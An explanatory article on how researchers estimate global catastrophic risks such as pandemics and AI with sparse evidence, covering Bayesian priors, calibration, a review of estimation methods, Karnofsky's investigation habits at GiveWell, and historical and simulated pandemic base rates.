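# How researchers answer broad questions about global catastrophic risk when the evidence is weak

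## What makes questions about catastrophic risk hard to answer?

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that does serious harm on a global scale, such as a severe pandemic, a nuclear war or a large asteroid impact. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers at a few university centres, think tanks and foundations try to estimate how likely such events are. They mostly have to work without repeated experiments or long records of comparable cases. Funders and officials act on some view of these risks whether or not anyone has studied them.

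A different decision depends on each of these questions: how likely a severe pandemic is, how hard AI alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend) will be, and what the history of philanthropy teaches a funder.

Answers to the pandemic question help determine which risks get money. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, faced the question when choosing its causes. Holden Karnofsky, then its director, described the process to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*. Staff listed every global catastrophic risk they had heard of, from asteroids to geomagnetic storms. For each, they read a couple of papers, had a couple of conversations with experts and formed a first idea of how likely it was to cause a global catastrophe. They then rated the risks on importance, how little others were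 doing, and the prospects for progress. Pandemics and advanced AI both became major programmes. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) counted $99 million in grants for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and $196 million for potential risks from AI by December 2021.

What a funder should do about AI alignment depends partly on how hard the problem is. Karnofsky set out the dilemma in a 2022 appendix, *detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*. Most measures that help a careful developer reach powerful AI first also speed up the race, while most measures that encourage caution may cause the careful developer to lose its lead. If alignment is very hard, funders should spread the case for caution and press for coordination. If it is not, they could fund efforts to speed up the countries or laboratories that seem most likely to use the technology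 wisely. These policies work against each other, so a funder who misjudges the difficulty could do harm as well as waste the grant.

Funders can draw different lessons about how to give from the history of philanthropy. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that reading case studies of past successes pushed him towards "hits-based giving", in which a funder might back ten projects, each with a 90% chance of failure, in the hope that one huge success makes up for the rest. Someone who saw the same successes as lucky exceptions would stick to proven charities.

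### Rates, beliefs and scores

People mean two things by a probability. In the frequency-based sense, it is the long-run rate at which something happens when an experiment is repeated many times. In the subjective, or Bayesian, sense, it is a degree of belief, which a person holds for stated reasons and revises as evidence comes in. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) write in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* that the subjective sense dominates research on existential risk, though frequencies are more common in public health.

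Estimating how often something happens requires a record of past cases. The base rate of an event is how often events of its kind have happened, and the reference class is the set of past cases in which they are counted. If a river has flooded a town in five of the last hundred years, the base rate is 5% a year and the reference class is those hundred years. Counting only the years since the town built a dam will give a different figure. That count is better if the dam works, but the right reference class is often harder to choose.

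Degrees of belief need a starting point. This is the prior, the probability a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Bayes' theorem gives the revision, most simply in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Evidence about existential risk is sparse, and so, as Beard and colleagues observe, the choice of prior matters far more than in most sciences, where evidence accumulates until the prior hardly matters. Suppose one person starts with a 10% prior for some catastrophe this century and another with 0.1%, and both find evidence that is three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The first person moves to 25% and the second to 0.3%, so their estimates still differ by a factor of about eighty. Ten independent pieces of evidence of that strength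 would bring both of them above 98%.

A single outcome cannot show whether a degree of belief was right. The usual test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About nine in ten of the things a well-calibrated person calls 90% likely come true. Karnofsky explained to Wiblin and Harris that such a person doesn't have to know what will happen, but does know how often to expect to be wrong.

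The Brier score measures accuracy over a run of forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Good calibration does not guarantee a good score. Someone who says 50% about ten events, five of which happen, is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25, while someone who says 90% about ten events, nine of which happen, is just as well calibrated and scores 0.09.

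### Where the usual methods break down

The worst catastrophes have never happened, so researchers have no outcomes to check their estimates against. Beard and colleagues quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic claims "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". Researchers can also misjudge lesser disasters when the record is short. If a certain kind of asteroid strike has a true chance of 0.004 a year, the chance that a century of records contains no such strike is 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 67%. An analyst with only that blank century to go on would underestimate the risk. The risk modeller Gordon Woo recommends counting near misses as well, in this case asteroids that passed close by. But near misses cannot fill every gap, because no living observer could find human extinction in the record, however likely it once was. Researchers call this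 the "anthropic shadow".

It is also unclear what experiment would settle the alignment question. Karnofsky has called such questions "wicked problems". He wrote in the *detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century* that he could not easily describe even a hypothetical result that would make him confident an AI system was safe.

Researchers can sometimes use theory to estimate a risk when there is no historical record to draw on, as when physicists calculate the chance that a particle collider will cause a disaster. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that such a figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose the calculation gives one in a billion, and there is one chance in a thousand that it contains a serious mistake. The overall risk then depends almost entirely on how likely the disaster is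 if the physicists are wrong, which their calculation does not estimate.

Where a record exists, researchers disagree about which part of it to count. Past pandemics are an obvious reference class for the next one, but air travel, megacities and factory farms may have raised the risk since, while laboratories have tightened their safety standards. The same difficulty affects solar storms. Beard and colleagues cite the geophysicist Jeffrey Love, who compared his estimate for a very large storm with another researcher's and could conclude only that the probability lay "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". AI alignment has no obvious reference class. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has collected past failures of AI systems to predict future ones, but he gave no probabilities for those, and it is hard to see how he could have used past failures to predict the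 behaviour of much more capable machines. The philanthropy casebook that Karnofsky began with covered a hundred successes and no failures, so it could not be used to calculate a success rate.

Feedback is also slow. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that he would allow between five and twenty years before hoping to see the effect of a grant. For work on catastrophic risk, he looked to intermediate signs, such as more people doing research on AI safety. Scoring rules help little over such periods. If one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year, another puts it at 0.1%, and twenty years pass without one, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001. Both scores are excellent, though the estimates differ by a factor of ten. Twenty years without a catastrophe is also weak evidence about which forecaster is right, since it had a probability of 82% on the higher estimate and 98% on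 the lower. Hits-based giving has a similar problem, because ten independent grants that each have a 10% chance of success will all fail about 35% of the time, even when the policy is right.

An estimate may also change the behaviour it describes. If a government believes a pandemic forecast and stockpiles vaccines, the forecast may turn out too high as a result. Beard and colleagues deal with this by assuming "business as usual", meaning that people go on reducing risk about as much as they did when the assessor made the estimate. They suspect that this assumption generally overstates future risk, but allow that it could also understate the risk, because economic development can leave global systems more fragile.

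Then there is the matter of what counts as a catastrophe. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, or GCRI, took this up in his 2020 reply to Beard, Rowe and Fox. Every study sets some minimum severity, and the probability of catastrophe is the probability that an event passes that minimum. For any one kind of event, this gives two quantities to estimate:

probability of catastrophe = probability that the event occurs × probability that its harm passes the threshold, if it occurs

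The probability of a catastrophe depends on how "catastrophic" is defined. Suppose, for illustration, that a certain kind of pandemic has a 10% chance of occurring this century and, if it occurs, a 5% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity and a 0.01% chance of causing human extinction. The chance of a "catastrophic pandemic" is then 0.5% under the first threshold and 0.001% under the second, so two researchers who agreed about every fact could publish figures that differ by a factor of 500. Estimating the two probabilities also requires different knowledge. An epidemiologist may have a good idea of how often new pathogens spread but little idea of how the survivors of a very severe pandemic would cope.

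Researchers set different thresholds for catastrophe. Beard and colleagues include the collapse of civilisation alongside extinction, and they describe a study in which David Manheim asked specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. Even extinction, which sounds precise, is a poor definition of existential catastrophe. The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will inevitably go extinct at some time, so the word alone does not identify what people fear.

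### A map of the methods

Researchers have published many estimates despite the weak evidence, though critics dispute whether anyone should act on them. Beard and colleagues collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and sorted the available methods into ten types. They rated each method from Very Low to High on four criteria. Rigour is how well the method uses the limited evidence. Handling of uncertainty is whether it lets researchers state their confidence and correct for bias. Accessibility is whether a small research group could apply it, and utility is whether its results are credible and useful to policymakers.

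| Method | Where the number comes from | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | General reasoning about humanity's place in history | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | A simple formula applied to past events | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | A failure traced back through its possible causes | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
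| Bayesian networks | Linked variables with conditional probabilities | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | Existing models of climate, disease or asteroids | High | High | Very Low | High |
| Individual opinion | One person's judgement | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | The average or median of many judgements | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
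| Weighted aggregation | An average that favours some judges over others | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation | Experts after training, guided questions or discussion | High/Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | The price of bets on the outcome | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Every method rates Low or Very Low on at least one criterion. The "doomsday argument", the best known of the analytical arguments at the top of the table, produces very different estimates depending on the version used. It starts from the premise that we are unlikely to be living in the first few per cent of human history, and derives a limit on how much history is still to come. One version gives a less than 2.5% chance that humanity will not survive another 5,100 years, and another gives a 20% chance that it will not survive the next century. Beard and colleagues would still keep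 such arguments as a source of priors, which is reasonable only if people remember how far apart those priors are.

In the GCRI summary of his reply, Baum notes that methods rated well on rigour, uncertainty and utility are rated badly on accessibility, which means that good estimates take more work. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted this trade-off in their answer to him in *Existential Risk Assessment*, but argued that the field could easily improve both the quality and the accessibility of its methods. Their original review supports this view. A few hours of training with free tools can make most people's statements of uncertainty reliable, yet few of those who had published subjective estimates reported any such training or stated how uncertain they were.

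Much of the literature on catastrophic risk relies on judgement. Of the 66 sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% relied at least in part on the subjective opinion of the author or of others, without direct reference to specific models, data or analytical arguments. Every source on AI fell into this group, including one that used a fault tree. A formal structure like this still depends on judgement if somebody has to supply the probabilities. Beard and colleagues point out that other sciences use expert opinion successfully, but they argue that researchers on existential risk often gather it carelessly and that weak estimates keep circulating when better ones exist.

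Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel's 2013 evaluation of methods, on which Beard and colleagues draw, describes several ways to structure a single person's judgement. An assessor can divide the risk into separate threats and put a probability on each. Or the assessor can state how far each piece of evidence, taken alone, supports survival or extinction. Evidence that people adapt well to new environments might give 30% support to the view that humanity will last a thousand years and 10% to the view that it will not, leaving 60% uncommitted. A formula then combines the pieces of evidence. In a third technique, the assessor imagines routes to extinction and estimates what share of all possible futures they make up. The reviewers thought that no one had yet applied any of these techniques well to existential risk.

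Tonn and Stiefel wanted to give the results of all methods to a panel of experts, who would form an overall judgement. Beard and colleagues disagreed, fearing that pooling would blur perspectives that are useful because they differ, and that the extra work would discourage people from doing the studies at all. They preferred that researchers choose the method that fits their resources and purpose, and they asked for much wider use of structured procedures such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer in rounds and see one another's anonymised reasons between rounds.

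The table is only a rough guide. Its ratings are the informal judgement of Beard, Rowe and Fox, who were less sure of several entries, and nobody has tested them against the accuracy of each method's forecasts. It is also several years old. When they wrote, no one had used the Delphi technique to put numbers on existential risk, and the surveys on AI were mostly unstructured. Since then, specialists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts) have answered questions about AI and dangerous pathogens in a 2022 forecasting tournament. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a modified Delphi procedure to estimate how much language models add to particular risks.

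*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, drew on 272 experts in 37 countries. For each risk they knew about, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each was in the next five years. The pilot ran into Baum's problem. The organisers had set the lower bound for a "catastrophic" financial loss at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after finding that existing estimates already put current damage above $10 billion.

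Even with better procedures, it is hard to find people qualified to answer these questions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that experts are scarce, seldom know both AI development and the field in which the harm would occur, and are expensive to consult properly. The workshop left open whether superforecasters could make useful estimates on such technical questions, and some participants were keen to find out whether language models could replace the experts.

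## How does an investigator work through a question that no field owns?

When experts are scarce and no discipline covers the whole question, one person or a small team often has to reach an answer by reading, asking specialists and writing. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, has described how he does this, including the parts that went badly.

*The Wicked Problem Experience* calls a problem "wicked" if it is vaguely defined and has no clear goal or way to tell when, or whether, it has been solved. Someone writing an academic paper usually has a sense of how much evidence the field will accept as enough, but there is no such standard for someone asking where to donate, or whether AI could make this the most important century in history. Each sub-question could also take a lifetime to study. Estimating how likely a severe pandemic is, for example, involves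 virology, laboratory safety, hospital capacity and the history of quarantine, and the investigator has to decide how far to go into each while still working out what the main question is.

### Minimal-trust investigations

Most people take almost everything they believe on trust. In *Minimal-trust investigations*, Karnofsky (2021) estimates that 99% of his own beliefs rest on trust, and thinks this is reasonable. For example, he brushes his teeth twice a day but has never read a study on it. In a minimal-trust investigation, he suspends his trust in other people's judgement and studies the case for and against a claim, ideally until he can keep up with the experts on that narrow point.

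His main example is GiveWell's early work on insecticide-treated bednets, which protect sleepers from the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The usual case for them was strong. Randomised trials had found that nets reduce malaria and deaths, and a review by Cochrane, a respected publisher of medical evidence reviews, estimated that they save 5.6 lives a year for every thousand children protected. A net costs a few dollars. But when Karnofsky read the review and many of the trials behind it, he found that some researchers had visited homes daily or weekly to check that people were using the nets properly, whereas charities do nothing like this. The most recent trial had ended in 2001, and none had tested the long-lasting nets that charities now hand out. Mosquitoes might also have become resistant to the insecticide since then.

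GiveWell therefore had to find out whether nets still worked under ordinary conditions. Its staff collected surveys of net use, watched distributions and asked charities for their records. Some people told them that malaria fell wherever nets arrived, but in at least one case the malaria figures behind this claim came from a model that assumed nets reduce malaria. Karnofsky concluded that people probably used their nets as intended 60–80% of the time, about as often as in the trials. He thought the case for nets held up, though he still worried about insecticide resistance. This was one of the investigations in which the conventional view survived best, and it still took him at least dozens of hours, spread over years.

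### GiveWell's first recommendations

Karnofsky's account of GiveWell's first year shows how a question can change while people work on it. He reconstructed the story from memory long afterwards and warns that it is probably not literally accurate, but much of it can be checked against what GiveWell published at the time.

In 2007 Karnofsky and his co-founder, Elie Hassenfeld, set out to find the charities that do the most good per dollar. They chose five causes, from saving lives in Africa to job training in New York, and offered grants of at least $25,000 to persuade charities to share their evidence. According to GiveWell's *Overview* of the African cause, they invited 107 organisations to apply, received 59 applications, studied 12 finalists and recommended three. Their first choice was Population Services International, or PSI, which sells subsidised condoms and bednets. They estimated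 that it saved a life for every $650 to $1,000.

The founders planned to choose a winner for this cause largely by cost per life saved. But another of the three ran rural health centres that did much besides preventing deaths, and the third repaired cleft lips and other deformities. In its *Year 1* review, written in 2008, GiveWell admitted that the like-for-like comparison had failed and that its choices within each cause rested largely on intuitive arguments.

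Karnofsky also had trouble explaining the recommendations. He first wrote that GiveWell had looked for the charity that saves the most lives per dollar. But it had not found one, and he had no idea how to compare these charities with cancer research, which he had left out. He then changed the description to "the charity that can prove rigorously" that it saved the most lives. But GiveWell had written on its own page about PSI that neither PSI's sales figures nor its surveys conclusively demonstrated an impact, and GiveWell was more confident in its understanding of two lower-ranked charities.

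His next draft overcorrected. It described an arbitrary choice of cause, a round of emails to strangers, a quick application process and a largely aesthetic preference for PSI. It was honest, but he could not see why anyone would want to read it.

After a break he settled on something in between. The top charities would be those with "verifiable, demonstrated impact" and room for more funding, ranked by estimated cost-effectiveness. To defend this, he wanted to make sure that none of the 48 organisations that had not applied had good evidence on their websites. He checked six in the first hour and expected to finish in eight hours. Then a water charity's website led him to research on wells. Two weeks later he was still reading about wells, iron supplements and community health workers, and had covered a third of the list. He gave himself one more week to finish and reached 60%.

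Karnofsky now thinks he was trying to establish claims that he only needed to avoid making. The published page opens by saying that GiveWell examined 59 organisations' evidence and recommends the three that did best, which is true regardless of what the other 48 had on their websites. It then calls PSI the best way "we know of" to save lives in Africa.

The founders had hoped to publish reviews for all five causes by Thanksgiving, but they ran short of time. In November they worked a combined 210 hours a week, cut large amounts of planned content and moved unanswered points to a list for later. By early December GiveWell had published its reviews for employment assistance and Africa, the latter on 6 December. The other three causes had to wait until about May. Karnofsky's memory of the numbers of charities matches the record exactly, but he remembers the global poverty reviews appearing soon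 after the African ones, when they were among those delayed until about May.

GiveWell later changed its answer. Six days after the launch, PSI told GiveWell that it had overstated the lives PSI saved per dollar. Earlier corrections had all been in a charity's favour, so Karnofsky gave PSI a $500 prize (GiveWell, 2007). By 2010 PSI was no longer a top-rated charity. It had argued that 82 of 163 studies of its work found a statistically significant effect on at least one measure of behaviour, but GiveWell thought this test too generous. If a programme had no effect and each study tracked fourteen independent measures, about half the studies would still find at least one "significant" result by chance at the usual 5% threshold (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%). GiveWell also found that bednet use had risen by 12–14% in PSI's areas and by 23–28% across Sub-Saharan Africa. It did not take this as proof that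 PSI had no impact, and still guessed that PSI did more good per dollar than 99% of international aid charities.

### The working rules

Karnofsky drew several working rules from experiences like this. The first is to write down a view long before being qualified to hold it. In *Learning By Writing*, Karnofsky (2022) illustrates this with the claim that human life has steadily improved throughout history. He read the relevant parts of two books that defend the claim, looked for critics who had replied to them, and then wrote a bold paragraph in its favour, arguing that even hunter-gatherers fitted the trend because they were very violent.

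Writing early shows where an argument is weak. Someone starting on pandemic risk might write that no natural disease is likely to kill a tenth of humanity, then notice that the sentence leaves out engineered diseases. But people may also grow attached to what they have written and read everything afterwards with the aim of defending it.

Karnofsky's remedy is to list the weaknesses of his own case and then, if he feels uneasy about it, argue the opposite. All his charts came from books that might be biased, and he had only skimmed the critics, so he wrote a second paragraph. It claimed that hunter-gatherers had got important things right, such as gender relations and mental health, and that farming had ruined these. He now thinks both paragraphs were wrong. After several more rounds, he concluded that early humans were violent, but that violence probably got worse after agriculture developed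 and only later declined. Someone who keeps switching sides may never settle on an answer. One reader of *Learning By Writing* expected to go back and forth almost without end, persuaded by each new argument.

The next step is to read selectively. Karnofsky rarely reads a book from start to finish. He skips to the passages most likely to change his mind about the main claim and reads those closely, often several times. This saves a lot of time, but an investigator who reads only to answer known questions can easily miss a question that nobody has thought to ask.

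Many sub-questions then have to wait. In *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, Karnofsky recalls asking GiveWell colleagues whether they would rather spend another 100 hours on a point or write a few sentences giving their best guess and add it to "Questions for further investigation". He thinks GiveWell got to nearly all of these questions over several years. But a postponed question may be the decisive one. GiveWell had already noted on its 2007 page on PSI that PSI might merely be undercutting other sellers, without getting more people to own or use nets. PSI lost its place three years later over much the same doubt.

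How good does the evidence have to be? Karnofsky aims for the minimum rigour that would still make a piece the best available answer to its question. To judge this, he asks how many hours a critic would need to show that the conclusion is well off the mark, or much shakier than the author claims. He distinguishes three critics:

- "A-hardness" is the time needed by the best-placed critic in the world.
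- "B-hardness" is the time needed by the best critic one could reach without much difficulty, who may know the topic very well.
- "C-hardness" is the time needed by a reasonably smart critic with no special knowledge.

He recalls that GiveWell became much better at keeping donors once its C-hardness reached about ten hours, and guesses that its A-hardness is now above 100 hours. The measure is sensible when nobody can prove the conclusion, but work can score well on it just because it is hard to criticise. Donors could question an estimate of extinction risk for ten hours without refuting it, because neither side has any data. A lack of criticism is even weaker evidence. In its first year GiveWell put its sources online and opened a discussion forum, but hardly anyone used the forum or criticised the reviews.

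Knowing when to stop is harder, because an investigator cannot tell at the start how long the work should take. Karnofsky treats an early deadline as the date by which he must set a better one, and he keeps estimating when he would finish at his current pace. If the first two of twenty sub-questions took three weeks, the whole project will take thirty weeks, and he needs to cut something. He publishes when he can no longer easily find faults in the argument, and lets others look for them. An investigator who is tired or likes the answer will reach that point sooner.

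He usually advises changing a claim that proves too hard to defend. This worked for the GiveWell page, but an investigator who does it often enough ends up with an undisputed but useless conclusion. For example, "Pandemic risk is highly uncertain" is easy to defend but doesn't help a funder choose between vaccines and laboratory safety.

Karnofsky warns that he wrote these rules for conscientious people who exhaust themselves on impossible assignments. He believes that most people who "investigate" important questions have the opposite fault, and that they write down what they already think and cite evidence they have not examined. He bases the rules on his own experience and that of his colleagues, and does not compare it with the experience of people who work differently.

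### Showing the reasoning

Other people can make little use of a judgement reached this way unless they can see what supports it. Luke Muehlhauser (2017) wrote Open Philanthropy's guide to "reasoning transparency", which means writing so that readers can see what supports each claim and how confident the author is. He wants readers to be able to answer "How should I update my view in response to this?" Methods sections and shared data in scientific papers help, but many papers give little indication of how confident their authors are in each claim, and some cite an entire book without a page number.

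His first recommendation is to open with a summary that links each main point to the section supporting it, so readers can go straight to whatever they doubt. He also asks authors to mark the considerations that matter most, and criticises his own report on carbohydrates and obesity for not making clear that he had given randomised trials more weight than the other evidence he discussed.

The third recommendation is to state how confident one is in each major claim and what kind of support it has. Words such as "plausible" are often enough, but readers interpret them differently, so important claims may need numbers. Open Philanthropy's case for working on AI depended on the chance of transformative AI within twenty years, so it stated that chance numerically, as "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". When David Roodman, one of its researchers, revised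 his estimate for a solar storm as large as the one in 1859, he gave 0.70% per decade with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0% to 11.6%. Without the interval, readers could not have known that its upper end was more than sixteen times his best estimate.

Support for a claim can range from a close reading of studies the author is qualified to assess to a half-remembered conversation. Muehlhauser will write "Supposedly (I haven't checked)" before a claim he has taken from a review article. In a report on insomnia, he estimated the cost of new trials and added that the figures came from vague memories of conversations and might be wrong by a factor of ten. Few journals would print such a caveat, but a funder can use it to judge how much to rely on the figures.

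Here is an invented sentence about pandemic risk, as it might appear in an ordinary report:

> Experts agree that the threat of a severe pandemic is growing.

And here it is after following Muehlhauser's advice, with equally invented details:

> I think there is about a 65% chance that a pandemic killing at least 10 million people is more likely in the next thirty years than it was in the last thirty. My main reason is the growth of air travel and livestock farming, which I know about from skimming two review articles. A virologist I spoke to agreed. I have not looked into whether better vaccines cancel out the increase, and good evidence that they do would bring my estimate below 50%.

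The second version gives a threshold and a period, so two people can tell whether they are arguing about the same thing. It also cites one virologist and two articles instead of "experts", and identifies the research most worth doing next. These details don't make the 65% better founded, and a careless reader might trust the estimate more because it is a number.

Transparency also takes time. GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that funds bednets, has 125 endnotes. Muehlhauser advises most analysts against documenting their reasoning this thoroughly. He would rather they said openly that their reasons would take too long to explain.

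### Objections

One reader of Karnofsky's story suggested, without fully endorsing the idea, that finding good global health charities was never a wicked problem. A donor could read the existing research on global health priorities, use a few rules of thumb to pick the best interventions, and find charities that carry them out. Supposedly, Giving What We Can, a group that encourages donations, had arrived at the Against Malaria Foundation in much less time, and the philosopher Peter Singer had made recommendations nearly as good. Karnofsky replied that he believed Giving What We Can had based its recommendation on GiveWell's, and that Singer had generally not recommended GiveWell's top charities before GiveWell did. He accepted that a quick method often gets part of the way, but he thought details matter more as more money follows the advice, partly because a charity can game a quick method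 more easily.

The objection is stronger than this reply suggests. GiveWell's first round took about two months per cause and drew heavily on existing estimates of disease burden, yet GiveWell later demoted the charity it had ranked first. It could correct itself because it could compare bednet use in one place with use in another. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk that way. If charity research is the easier problem, GiveWell's later success is poor evidence that the same habits produce good answers about pandemics or AI.

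An investigator's own biases can also skew the answer. The same person chooses the topic, the sub-questions, the reading and when to stop, and can lean the same way each time. Muehlhauser began his report on consciousness with four assumptions about the subject, ended more convinced of them, and told readers that this might reflect confirmation bias. Arguing the other side and asking for feedback both help, though friendly reviewers may share the author's assumptions. Wanting the work to succeed can also bias investigators. In 2007, GiveWell's staff posted praise for it online under names that hid their connection. GiveWell apologised publicly, and its board penalised the staff involved.

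Another investigator may not be able to reproduce the judgement. For his report on consciousness, Muehlhauser used intuition to estimate the probabilities that various animals are conscious, and only afterwards asked himself which factors had influenced him, so no one else could recompute his figures. A reader who used Karnofsky's approach to study a different malaria programme ended up much less convinced of it than Karnofsky had been of bednets, and traced the difference to a distrust of older studies. Some judgements are easier to retrace. Roodman published 800 megabytes of data and code with his review of research on incarceration, and Joe Carlsmith's report on AI risk gives a probability for each step of its argument. A reader who can see every step may still put different numbers on them.

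Finally, an investigator could simply defer to the experts. Karnofsky says that about half the time he ends up agreeing with them, or with conventional wisdom, after investigating. For most questions, that is a good argument for deferring to them from the start. Investigation is more worthwhile when the decision depends on something the experts have not studied. For example, GiveWell needed to know how well malaria nets work when nobody checks that people use them, but researchers had tested the nets with someone checking.

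An investigation can also help someone decide whom to trust. Karnofsky studies one small part of a topic closely, looks for people who reason well about that part, and then relies on them for the rest. He judges them more by how thoughtful and responsive they are than by whether they agree with him, since an outsider can easily misunderstand even the small part. He admits that the method can miss someone who understands the whole topic well but has never looked into that part. An investigator studying pandemic risk might accept virologists' account of how a pathogen spreads and spend the time on whether food and power supplies would survive the loss of a tenth of the workforce, a question outside virologists' expertise.

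## What can past events tell us about the chance of a pandemic?

Researchers can start estimating pandemic risk by counting past events, which they can't do for AI alignment. Large epidemics have occurred many times, and written records of them go back centuries. But the estimate depends on which epidemics researchers count and over how long a period.

### Counting past pandemics

Between 1900 and 2025, two pandemics each killed at least 10 million people: the influenza of 1918–1920 and COVID-19. This count leaves out HIV/AIDS, which has spread over decades. Two events in 126 years give a base rate of 1.6% a year for pandemics of this size.

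If the count is zero, the base rate is zero too, which is too low for something that has merely not happened yet. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a remedy, the rule of succession. Its prior is that every annual probability from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and it updates this on the record:

chance of an event next year = (events so far + 1) ÷ (years observed + 2)

After n years without an event, the chance for the next year is 1/(n + 2), so a blank century gives 1/102, or about 1%. Here is the rule applied to several ways of counting pandemics:

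| Pandemics counted | Period | Events | Base rate per year | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 million deaths | 1900–2025 | 2 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| As severe as 1918, in share of humanity killed per year | 1900–2025 | 1 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| As severe as 1918 | 1921–2025 | 0 | 0% | 0.9% |
| As severe as 1918 | 1600–2025 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| At least a tenth of humanity killed | 1600–2025 | 0 | 0% | 0.2% |

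The top row also depends on how one counts deaths. Countries had reported about 6.5 million COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2022, but Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, estimate that the disease directly killed 11 to 12 million people in 2020 and 2021. If one uses reported deaths, COVID-19 falls below the threshold and Laplace's rule gives 1.6% instead of 2.3%.

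A longer record still leaves the chance of a pandemic uncertain. The sixth-century plague of Justinian may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*). Starting the bottom row in the year 500 includes that plague but lowers the estimate from 0.23% to 0.13%, because it also adds eleven centuries. Counting the Black Death as a second such event raises the estimate only to 0.20%.

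Laplace's prior is also strange for pandemics. Before any data come in, it gives a 50% chance of a catastrophe in the first year. Its estimates also depend on the unit of time. After a hundred years without an event, the rule gives a 50% chance of at least one in the next century if one counts by year, but a one-in-three chance if one treats the record as a single century.

### From small epidemics to large ones

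Small epidemics are much more common than large ones, so researchers use them to estimate the chance of a large one. They fit a curve to the sizes of all recorded epidemics, extend it to sizes that are rare or have never been recorded, and combine it with an estimate of how often new epidemics start.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, assembled data on 476 epidemics since 1600. They measured each epidemic's intensity as its deaths per year divided by the world's population when it began. They counted outbreaks of the same disease that overlapped in time as one epidemic. They wanted to know how diseases behave without vaccines or cures, so they left out epidemics that were still active and any that vaccines or treatments had ended. In practice this excluded everything after 1945 and left 395 epidemics. They had death tolls for 182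 of these, knew that another 108 had each killed fewer than 10,000 people, and treated the remaining 105 as small.

A single curve fitted epidemic intensities across almost four orders of magnitude. At the high end, the curve becomes a power law with an exponent of −0.71, which means that with each tenfold increase in intensity, the chance of an epidemic exceeding that intensity falls to about one-fifth of its previous value (10⁻⁰·⁷¹ ≈ 0.19).

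The number of new epidemics a year had varied ninefold over the centuries, so the team estimated it separately for each twenty-year period. For rare events, the sum is then close to a simple multiplication:

annual chance of a severe epidemic ≈ new epidemics per year × chance that each one is severe

Under the fitted curve, each new epidemic has about a 0.35% chance of matching the intensity of the 1918 flu pandemic. The published results imply roughly 0.7 new epidemics a year in 2000–2019, so the annual chance of a pandemic that intense was about 0.25%, or once in 400 years. New epidemics were more frequent around 1918, and the same calculation for that time gives one such pandemic every 91 years. A conventional method that assumes a constant rate gives one every 235 years.

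Marani and colleagues estimate a return time of 59 years for a pandemic that kills people as fast as COVID-19 did. But lockdowns and quarantines held COVID-19 deaths down, and one modelling study suggested that some countries would have had up to eight times as many without them. Multiplying the intensity by eight lengthens the return time to 209 years. The paper's headline figure, a 38% chance of experiencing such a pandemic in a hundred-year lifetime, is based on this higher, uncontrolled death rate. The same calculation for the death rate people actually experienced gives 82%.

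The 95% interval around the 400-year figure is 332 to 489 years, which is surprisingly narrow for an event with one example. The team obtained it by randomly changing the historical intensities by up to 50% and refitting the curve, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape.

### Simulating the missing events

Insurers face a similar shortage of data on earthquakes and floods, and fill the gaps with simulated disasters. Madhav and colleagues do this for epidemics. They draw the properties of each outbreak from probability distributions and simulate its spread through a world population with realistic travel, medical technology and public health measures. The simulations produce millions of epidemics in 100,000 versions of "next year". If a pandemic that kills at least 10 million people begins in 4,200 of those years, the estimated annual probability of such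 a pandemic is 4.2%.

These are the results for respiratory diseases, which account for nearly all the expected deaths:

| Deaths worldwide, at least | Chance per year | Chance over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6.3% | 80% |
| 10 million | 4.2% | 66% |
| 25 million | 2.6% | 48% |
| 100 million | 0.6% | 14% |

The simulated outbreaks kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, though almost no single year would have a death toll near that average. Roughly half of the outbreaks kill about 120 people each. The 1.4% that kill more than 50 million people each account for 68% of all the deaths.

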